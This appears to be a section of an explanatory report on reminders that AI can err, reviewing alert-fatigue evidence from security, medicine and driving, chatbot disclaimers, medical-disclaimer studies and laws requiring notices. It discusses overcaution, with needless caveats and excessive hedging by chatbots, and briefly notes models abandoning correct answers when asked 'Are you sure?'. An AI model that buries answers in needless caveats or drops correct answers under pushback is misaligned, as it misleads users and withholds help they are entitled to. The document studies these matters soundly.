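High trust is also an imperfect reason to interrupt someone. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that it may be justified if the AI is much better than the user. Since trust describes the user and not the answer, a pause triggered by trust is as likely to interrupt a right answer as a reminder shown at random to the same person. The added reasons can help more, because they give the user something to check.

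Most products can't ask users to rate their trust after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from simpler signs, such as how often the AI had been right in the last five cases, and also trained a model to predict it. They scored each method with F1, which combines the share of relevant moments a method catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A method that catches half of the high-trust moments, and is right in half of its alarms, scores 0.5. None of their methods scored higher, even though most had access to the correct answers, which a chatbot usually lacks.

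## Repeated warnings in computer security, medicine and driving

No study has yet followed users of AI advice through months of reminders and counted the right and wrong answers they accept. Computer security, medicine and driving have much longer records of how people respond to repeated warnings, often from real use.

Most of these warnings are hazard alerts about a particular event, such as an app trying to record the user, two drugs interacting, or a driver's hands being off the wheel. These alerts can be false, but someone who ignores a true one misses information about that event. A general reminder that AI can make mistakes is always true but isn't specific to the answer beside it, so users learn nothing new from rereading it and have even less reason to keep paying attention. Inconsistency cues are the closest equivalent to hazard alerts in AI advice, so evidence from these fields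 applies more directly to cues than to general reminders.

### Security warnings

Researchers at Brigham Young University measured habituation to security warnings with fMRI, a brain scan that tracks activity through blood flow. In an early study, Anderson, Vance and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual areas fell sharply when people saw the same warnings again. It fell less for repeated pictures of ordinary software. The researchers concluded that habituation comes from how the brain works, not from laziness or carelessness. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) then found that people habituated less to a warning that changed its appearance. With repeated warnings, brain activity dropped sharply after only the second exposure, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated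 to Security Warnings on Computers*.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eye movements on five consecutive days to see whether attention recovers after a break. Each day, participants saw 40 warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the other half changed each time, gaining a symbol or a red background, or jiggling or zooming as they appeared.

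People's eyes came to rest on a warning an average of 9.1 times in three seconds on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth. Within a day, the number of these fixations fell by about 0.25 with each repetition, or 0.76 from the first showing to the fourth. Overnight, it rose by about 0.37, roughly half of what had been lost. Recovery may also have weakened during the week, but the evidence is borderline at best. Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline by about a third within a day and a fifth across days, but did not improve overnight recovery.

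People may still heed a warning that they look at less, so Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment. They built an app store for Android phones and had 102 students install and rank three apps each weekday for three weeks. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Four permissions were dangerous, such as deleting the user's photos, and participants had to pass a quiz on which ones to refuse. The researchers had made up the dangerous permissions and checked the apps, so the risk wasn't real.

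Participants saw about five permission warnings per weekday, far fewer than in the scanner. At the start, they refused 87% of the apps with a dangerous permission. After three weeks, the refusal rate had fallen to 55% among participants whose warnings always looked the same and 76% among those whose warnings kept changing. In the fitted model, each further warning lowered the odds of refusal by about 2.7% with the fixed design and 1.2% with the changing one. The odds of refusal were about twice as high when a warning came after a break of at least a day.

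The decline may have occurred partly because participants learned that installing a risky app did them no harm. But this was true of both groups, so it can't explain the 21-point difference between them. The changing design evidently helped people keep heeding the warnings.

People who looked at these warnings also learned something, because the list of permissions differed from app to app. A designer who restyled an AI disclaimer every few days might get users to look at it again, but they would find the same sentence. In terms of the threshold model, this could restore some of their caution without improving discrimination. (Even for the app store, the effect on discrimination is unknown, because the analysis covered only risky apps and not whether people also refused safe ones.)

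Vance and colleagues also summarise two online experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues that are relevant to how often to show a reminder, which seems to be untested for AI advice. In one, people saw the same message many times in quick succession before its content changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. In the other, showing a message more often cut the share who noticed such a change to a third. If a product puts a standing disclaimer under every answer and occasionally replaces it with a specific warning in the same place and style, users may miss the warning because they have learned not to read that part of the screen.

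### Drug-safety alerts

Hospital software checks prescriptions and alerts the prescriber to problems such as two drugs that interact or a dose that is too high for a patient with weak kidneys. The prescriber can usually override the alert, often by choosing a reason such as "will monitor".

Prescribers override most alerts about drug interactions. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of these alerts and put the average override rate at 79.8%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) reported a rate of 90% from 16 articles. An override can be the right decision, for example when the patient has taken both drugs together for years without trouble or the doctor is already monitoring the risk. High override rates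 therefore don't prove alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss alerts because there are too many or because too few are relevant.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies. In many of them, clinicians or pharmacists judged whether overrides were appropriate. The table shows figures from one of the 23, Nanji and colleagues' study of outpatient care. The last column multiplies the override rate by the share of overrides that the reviewers considered inappropriate.

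| Alert about | Overridden | Appropriate share of overrides | Alerts wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. An override rate, like a count of accepted AI answers, doesn't separate good decisions from bad ones.

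Judgements of which overrides are appropriate also vary widely. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% for interaction alerts alone. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. An average would mean little, because hospitals and their software differ and researchers developed separate criteria for each study.

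Researchers rarely measure alert fatigue itself. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined it in measurable terms, using the number of alerts. They argue that fatigue is a more likely explanation if clinicians override all types of alert at similar rates. If clinicians inappropriately dismiss one type more often than others, they may be misjudging its importance, and a clearer message could help more than fewer alerts. The results in the table are mixed by this test, because doctors dismissed allergy and kidney alerts alike but accepted most alerts about duplicate drugs.

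Ray and colleagues recommend measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. Researchers could do the same for AI reminders by comparing how many wrong answers people reject in the first week and in later weeks. They would also need to count how many right answers people reject, because people who had started rejecting more answers of every kind would otherwise seem to show no fatigue.

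Alerts that are rare and specific may hold people's attention for longer. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break these drugs down. Prescribers accepted 60% of the alerts in 2020, 66% in 2022 and 60% in 2024, with no significant change over the five years. There were only about nine alerts a week, so each prescriber may have seen too few to grow tired of them. Prescribers accepted 40% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and 96% for those who hadn't.

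A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units tested whether software that warned only about high-risk drug combinations would improve prescribing. The units switched to it at different times. Among 9,887 patients, staff gave these combinations 12% less often after adjustment for other factors. Five of the units had used interaction alerts before and four had not, so the result combines the benefits of removing poor alerts and introducing good ones.

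*Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems*, by contrast, found that override rates stayed high even after hospitals greatly reduced the number of alerts. Both results can be true because the Dutch trial counted the drugs patients received, not overrides. Alerts can also change prescriptions without clearly helping patients. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, reviewed eight studies with 43,413 patients. Alerts roughly doubled the odds that prescribers changed their behaviour as intended, though the margin of error was wide. The odds of a harmful interaction were 14% lower with alerts, but this difference was not statistically significant.

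This evidence favours showing fewer, more reliable inconsistency cues. It gives less guidance on reminders, because they don't flag specific events, correctly or incorrectly. A hospital can improve its alerts by removing irrelevant ones, but showing "AI can make mistakes" less often doesn't make the statement more accurate.

### Attention reminders in cars

Partly automated cars can steer and keep their distance from other vehicles, but drivers still have to watch the road. Most of these cars remind drivers to pay attention when they seem inattentive. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how people adapt to such reminders in *Finding windows of opportunity*. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology conducted the research jointly. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model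 3 with Autopilot for a month.

The car monitored the driver's attention by detecting slight turns of the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a flashing light and a written instruction. If the driver didn't respond, it added beeps, then a continuous tone while the car slowed down. It then locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
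|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 284 | 328 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Average length of first-stage reminders | 3.5 s | 3.0 s | 3.0 s | 3.1 s |
| Lockouts | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The drivers learned to react before the reminder escalated, but showed no sign of becoming more attentive. In the periods around first-stage reminders, the share of time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points from the first week to the fourth. The share spent looking away from both the road and the car's display rose by 9 points, as did the share spent on activities unrelated to driving, such as using a phone. By week 4, drivers took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. Some had found that they could nudge the wheel with a knee.

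IIHS president David Harkey blamed the training that the system provides, and in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) he warned against teaching people that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds". The reminders were also a poor sign of inattention. In about half of the first-stage cases the researchers could classify, the driver already had a hand on the wheel. The reminder appeared on a screen in the middle of the car, which drew drivers' eyes away from the road. They looked at the road 77% of the time before a first-stage reminder and 56% during it.

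Escalation changed drivers' behaviour. The rate of escalated reminders fell by 64%, and lockouts became rare, but 12 of the 16 lockouts involved the same driver, so they are weak evidence about drivers in general. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to turn Autopilot back on during the same trip.

The study had no group without reminders, so the growing inattention may have come from familiarity with the car. In an earlier study of Volvo's partial automation, described in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, the likelihood that a driver would seem disengaged more than doubled over the first month. Reminders may therefore have made drivers more attentive than they would have been without them. Mueller and colleagues also looked only at the seconds around each reminder, so they can't say how attentive drivers were over a whole trip.

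Friction in AI interfaces could have the same problem. If software requires users to tick a box saying that they have checked an answer, it records only that they ticked the box. If it challenges anyone who accepts an answer within five seconds, users may learn to wait slightly longer without checking. It would be harder to get around a measure closer to the desired behaviour, such as whether users opened a source and found the relevant passage.

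Another approach is to leave people part of the task. Some cars let drivers make small steering adjustments without switching off the automation. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey in which owners of such cars were 40–48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in worrying situations. This is weak evidence, because people chose their own cars and reported what they would do, not what they did.

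### Planted threats and planted errors

Airport screeners face a different problem, since they can look at thousands of bags without seeing a bomb. Airports keep them alert with threat image projection, software that inserts the image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. A screener who reports it gets a message that the threat was fictional, and a screener who misses it finds out immediately. Supervisors can also use the records to see who needs more training.

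This reminds screeners that threats exist, but it also tests them and gives them feedback. Laboratory research on rare targets gives reason to expect it to work. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people search images for tools among other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. From later experiments, Wolfe's team concluded that rarity changed people's threshold for reporting a target, not their ability to see it. Short practice periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep a better threshold when targets became rare again.

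By this account, planted threats make people more willing to report a threat whether or not there is one, much as reminders should in the threshold model. That is worthwhile at an airport, where searching a harmless bag takes minutes and missing a bomb could kill hundreds. It is hard to establish whether the practice helps screeners find more real threats, because real bombs are so rare. High scores on planted threats don't prove that it does, since screeners may learn to recognise the software's set of images.

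No published trial seems to have planted errors in people's everyday AI-assisted work and measured whether they then caught more of the AI's own mistakes. Many experiments on AI advice have included deliberate errors, but to measure overreliance, not to reduce it. The closest evidence comes from a laboratory experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in which 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. People who had experienced the aid's failures during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard that it could fail, but even they didn't check everything they should have.

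Planted errors would give users feedback that reminders can't. Jones and colleagues found that people became warier of an unreliable assistant only when they learned which answers were wrong, and everyday users rarely find out. Software that plants an error has a record of it and can reveal it at once. Suppose an AI is wrong 2% of the time and the software plants errors in another 5% of its answers. Someone who asks 20 questions a day would see about 30 planted errors a month, along with 11 or 12 real ones. If they caught about half of the planted errors, the margin of error on their catch rate would be about 18 percentage points. A month's results could distinguish very careful users from very careless ones, but not rank people of similar skill.

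The planted errors would also raise the share of wrong answers from 2% to about 7%. Users who adjusted their caution to the higher rate would be too suspicious of the AI's unaltered answers. If they became less likely to accept right and wrong answers by the same amount, the change would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more than 49 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Planted errors could help users tell right answers from wrong ones, but only if they resembled the AI's real mistakes. Software can easily swap two digits in a table, but practice at spotting such swaps may not help anyone notice a mistaken argument that sounds plausible.

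The method also requires the software to know when a user has accepted an answer. When someone approves a piece of code or an insurance claim, the software can reveal a planted error before it does any harm. A chatbot usually can't tell when a user has accepted its answer, so the patient with the headache could close the app and act on a planted error before the chatbot reveals it.

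## Reminders in deployed chatbots and in law

Major chatbot companies rely mainly on a fixed line of text to remind users that AI can be wrong. BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini* quotes Gemini's footnote, "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it." ChatGPT and Claude carry similar lines. None of the major companies appears to plant errors to keep users alert. Lawmakers have started to require repeated reminders, but these mostly tell users that a chatbot isn't human, rather than that it can be wrong.

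### What the main chatbots show

Designers usually place the notice just below the box where users type, according to Shape of AI's design guide *Caveat*. Users are more likely to see it there while writing their next question than while deciding whether to believe the last answer. The guide recommends putting caveats where users make that decision and naming what to check, as in "Check dates for accuracy". It also advises designers to assume that users will ignore the caveats. Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* presents Gemini's disclaimer as an example of good practice.

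The companies' help pages are more specific. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists typical errors, including wrong dates, invented citations and overconfident answers to ambiguous questions, and advises people to use ChatGPT for a first draft. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* warns of convincing quotations with no basis in fact and tells users to scrutinise high-stakes advice. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* tells users not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal or financial advice. Such details can help people find errors, as in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment. But users have to leave the conversation to read these pages, and those who do probably have doubts already.

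Other reminders concern time spent chatting. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) announced a pop-up in long sessions that begins "Just checking in" and asks whether this is a good time for a break. The user can press "Keep chatting" or "This was helpful". OpenAI did not specify an interval and said it would keep adjusting when the reminders appear. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* reports that Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, announced a reminder for all users after an hour.

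Character.AI's disclaimer, which the policy tracker ConductAtlas reproduces, tells users that the chatbot is not a real person and adds, "Treat everything it says as fiction." That advice suits role-play, but a user who followed it literally when asking for facts would reject correct answers as well as wrong ones.

The main chatbot products do less to show users contradictions in their answers. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* explains that the same question can get two different answers, but presents this mostly as harmless variety. It suggests asking ChatGPT "Are you sure?" and then verifying the details elsewhere. Verifying elsewhere is essential because asking "Are you sure?" can make a model change a correct answer.

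Google has offered something closer to an inconsistency cue. *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, a Google help page from 2024, describes a button that searched the web for content similar to or different from Gemini's statements and highlighted the statements accordingly. Unlike asking the model again, a web search can expose a mistake that the model makes every time. But it can also confirm a mistake that many websites share, and users saw the highlights only if they pressed the button.

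### How many medical answers carry a disclaimer

Chatbots can also put caveats in the answers themselves. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often models released between 2022 and 2025 did this when sent 500 medical questions, three times each. It counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% in 2023, 7.5% in 2024 and 0.97% in 2025.

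Disclaimers did decline across the models tested, but less smoothly than these averages suggest. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers on mental health and 0.3% of those on drug safety. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash added one to 57.2% of its answers. If the 2024 average weights its nine models equally, the other eight averaged about 1.3%, so most of them had almost stopped adding disclaimers.

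Sharma and colleagues also report that the share of answers about medical images with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is doubtful. Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to 26.9% of its answers about mammograms, 68.8% about chest X-rays and 26.0% about skin images. The other three 2025 models had rates close to zero, so the equally weighted average across all four is about 10%.

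The study didn't involve users, so it can't show how they were affected. The researchers sent questions directly to the models through developer interfaces, so their data would not include notices built into apps. They also didn't count advice to see a doctor, which greatly affects the results.

In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) tested four models in July 2025 on 227 questions from real patients. They rated disclaimers and referrals on a single scale, from no disclaimer to urgent advice to see a professional. In 97% of the 908 answers, the model indicated that the patient should consult a professional, and more urgent cases got more urgent advice.

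The newest large count, *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), treats the two messages separately. It collected 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models, writing each case as a clinician, a relative or the affected person might describe it.

| Count | Message | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, 2025 models, text questions | Not a doctor or not qualified | 0.97% |
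| Reis and colleagues | Consult a professional | 97% |
| Flathers and colleagues, all answers | Not a doctor or not qualified | 11% |
| Flathers and colleagues, all answers | Consult a professional | 85% |
| Flathers and colleagues, relatives and affected people | Consult a professional | 95% |

Disclaimer rates varied widely around the 11% average. Twenty-one models disclaimed being qualified in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%. Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern by developer or generation, so the earlier decline doesn't apply to every newer model. Their figure for referrals is less certain than the one for disclaimers. In a check of 200 answers, human coders found advice to consult a professional in 74%, while the AI used for the counting found it in 85%.

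Disclaimer rates also vary with the task. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy* reports disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays, while Sharma and colleagues found them in at most 11.7% of its answers about mammograms. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers about back pain but only 28% of answers that involved images. A percentage for "medical disclaimers" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the study defined them and what questions it used.

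Advice to see a doctor can be more useful than "I am not a doctor", because it tells users what to do next. But the advice can contain the same error as the rest of the answer. A model that fails to recognise an emergency, as happened to the patient with the headache, may suggest seeing a doctor only if the pain persists. The advice also loses some of its value when it appears almost everywhere. Flathers and colleagues found it in 79% of answers about ordinary grief three weeks after the death of a spouse.

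### Whether every answer needs a caveat

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages excessive hedging and needless reminders that the user is talking to an AI. It tells models to express uncertainty when it "would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and to keep disclaimers brief on subjects such as medicine and law. The first version, from 2024, ranks possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By this ranking, adding a caveat to every answer would improve the wrong answers but make the right ones worse.

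Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists "needless caveats" among the familiar faults of an overcautious assistant. It says Claude should be "calibrated and transparent about its own confidence and reasoning", which includes sounding as sure as the evidence warrants, and should support people's independent thinking. According to the constitution, people may reasonably depend on an AI, as they do on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, if their trust responds to how reliable it is. This is close to the idea of appropriate reliance.

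Some evaluators now treat caveats as a possible defect. *MIRA* (2026), a benchmark for medical answers, scores "liability hedging" separately from factual accuracy. Its five-point scale runs from no disclaimers to "disclaimer-saturated", where the caveats dominate the answer.

Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, want a disclaimer in every medical output, adapted to the severity of the case and the likelihood that users will misunderstand. They argue that fluent, authoritative answers may lead people to think a clinician has approved them. They found that models with more accurate image diagnoses included fewer disclaimers (r = −0.64) and consider this a safety problem, since even a very accurate model can't replace professional care. By the earlier break-even calculation, though, a general warning is less necessary for a more accurate model unless the possible harm is very large, as it often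 is in medicine.

A better argument for routine disclosure is that models don't always detect their own errors. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and hedges on 6 of the wrong answers and 9 of the right ones. A user who checks the 15 hedged answers can find 6 errors, and only 4.7% of the remaining answers are wrong. If the model instead hedges on only 2 of the wrong answers and the same 9 right ones, the user can find 2 errors by checking 11 answers, and 9% of the rest are wrong. A user who assumes that unhedged answers are reliable will trust them too much, a risk that a standing disclaimer avoids.

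So the disagreement depends largely on how well models estimate their own uncertainty. Intermittent disclaimers don't help unless they appear when the risk is higher. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, the cases where DeepSeek R1 gave more disclaimers were hardly more likely to be the ones where it gave more potentially harmful answers. The comparison covers only ten invented cases, but it shows why the number of disclaimers is a poor measure of safety.

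Evidence from users gives routine medical disclaimers little support. *But it sounded confident* found only a modest and inconsistent link between disclaimers and people's willingness to seek a second opinion. Its participants still asked for chatbots to acknowledge their limits more explicitly and to recommend medical care more strongly in serious cases. A sensible compromise is to keep the standing notice, which hardly inconveniences users, and save caveats within answers for specific doubts or dangers.

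### Laws that require reminders

New York's law applies to AI companions, systems that hold sustained, personalised conversations simulating a human relationship. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires a clear notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. It doesn't require the opening notice more than once a day. Notices may be spoken or written and must state that the user is not communicating with a human, but they need not mention errors. The law took effect on November 5, 2025, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

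California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to a California Senate summary, operators must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if it would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the user is interacting with AI. By default, it must also remind the minor at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

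A California State Assembly analysis describes an earlier, stricter draft that required reminders every three hours for all users and banned unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging people to use the chatbot more. This combination suggests the bill's supporters were worried about compulsive use and emotional dependence, not factual mistakes. The California Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry supported the bill, while a coalition of trade organisations, including TechNet, opposed it.

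In December 2025, China's internet regulator also focused on dependence in draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities. Providers would have to make clear that users were interacting with AI and show a pop-up suggesting a break after two hours of continuous use. They would also have to give reminders to users who showed signs of excessive dependence. This last rule resembles the adaptive cues Okamura and Yamada tested, but its trigger is emotional dependence rather than a poor decision to rely on the AI.

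The table compares the notices in products with those in the two US laws.

| Notice | When it appears | Not human | Can be wrong | Take a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's footnote | Always | No | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT's break reminder | Long sessions | No | No | Yes |
| Character.AI's disclaimer | Always | Yes | Yes | No |
| New York, all users | Start and every three hours | Yes | No | No |
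| California, known minors | Every three hours | Yes | No | Yes |

A reminder that a chatbot isn't human can't be counted on to make people more careful with its answers. It might even make them less careful. Jones and colleagues' participants were at first more willing to switch to an AI's answer than to another person's, so people may take "not human" as a reason to trust an answer to a factual question.

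### Whether the reminders help isolated users

In an opinion paper published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* on February 18, 2026, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that these reminders may also fail at their purpose. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains that, in studies of people in relationships with chatbots, people became attached even though they knew they were talking to a chatbot. Lawmakers, however, assume that remembering this will make people less attached.

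Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think that reminders could strengthen attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because they believe that, unlike a person, it won't judge them or tell others. People also tend to feel closer to whoever or whatever they confide in. A reminder that the chatbot isn't human could therefore lead them to confide in it more and become more attached to it.

This second argument is hard to reconcile with the first. If a reminder doesn't weaken users' attachment because they already know the chatbot isn't human, it is unclear why one would make them confide more. It could do so by bringing the fact to mind at the right moment, but then it might also weaken some users' attachment. Only an experiment can determine which effect is larger.

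Their most serious concern is that reminders could distress users. Some users feel supported by a chatbot and sad that it isn't a person, and a reminder may make an isolated user feel lonelier. In the worst case, the researchers fear, it could contribute to suicidal thoughts about joining the chatbot in its own reality. Interviewed by Higley (2026) for *How to signal chatbots aren't human*, Campos-Castillo supports this by pointing to two teenagers who died and had written "I will shift" in their notebooks, a phrase from an online community about moving to alternate realities. Neither case shows that a reminder caused harm, and she acknowledges that other stress and mental health problems may have led both to their chatbot use and to their interest in that community.

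No published trial seems to have randomly assigned AI companion users to receive periodic reminders and measured their attachment or distress. The closest evidence is the three-week experiment on personal conversations with AI, in which the flattering AI's appeal was linked to feeling understood. This fits the view that forgetting they are talking to a machine isn't what makes people attached, but the experiment didn't test reminders.

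Lawmakers acted after news reports and parents' groups had linked chatbots to the deaths of young people, and they could reasonably choose a simple precaution before the evidence was complete. Laestadius criticises reminders for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot, so her criticism largely doesn't apply to California's rule for people who would otherwise be misled. California's reminder for minors also suggests a break, so it could reduce use even if it didn't change what young people believe about the chatbot.

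The criticism applies more to New York's rule. Someone who uses a companion chatbot for 40 minutes a day gets about 30 notices a month, all at the start of a conversation, while someone who talks to one for seven hours without stopping gets three in a day, two of them mid-conversation. Heavy users, some of whom have few other people to talk to, will see most of the interruptions that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about. The researchers want to know how to word reminders and when to pause them, for example during an emotionally intense conversation, rather than abolish them.

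From July 2027, California will require operators to report how often they have referred users to crisis services and what protocols they have for handling suicidal thoughts, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. This information won't be enough to evaluate the reminders, because researchers would need to know what users did after seeing them and how similar users fared without them.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

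Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. High-risk systems include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. An ordinary chatbot does not fall under Article 14 merely because people ask it for advice.

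These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses the act lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

The article doesn't require a disclaimer, and showing one would be a weak way to comply, because people can be aware of automation bias and still accept a wrong output, as many of Vicente and Matute's warned participants did. The article also requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. These requirements are closer to what helps people tell right outputs from wrong ones.

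For some biometric identification systems, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The second check is most useful if that person examines the evidence before learning what the system and the first person concluded, because otherwise both people may make the same mistake.
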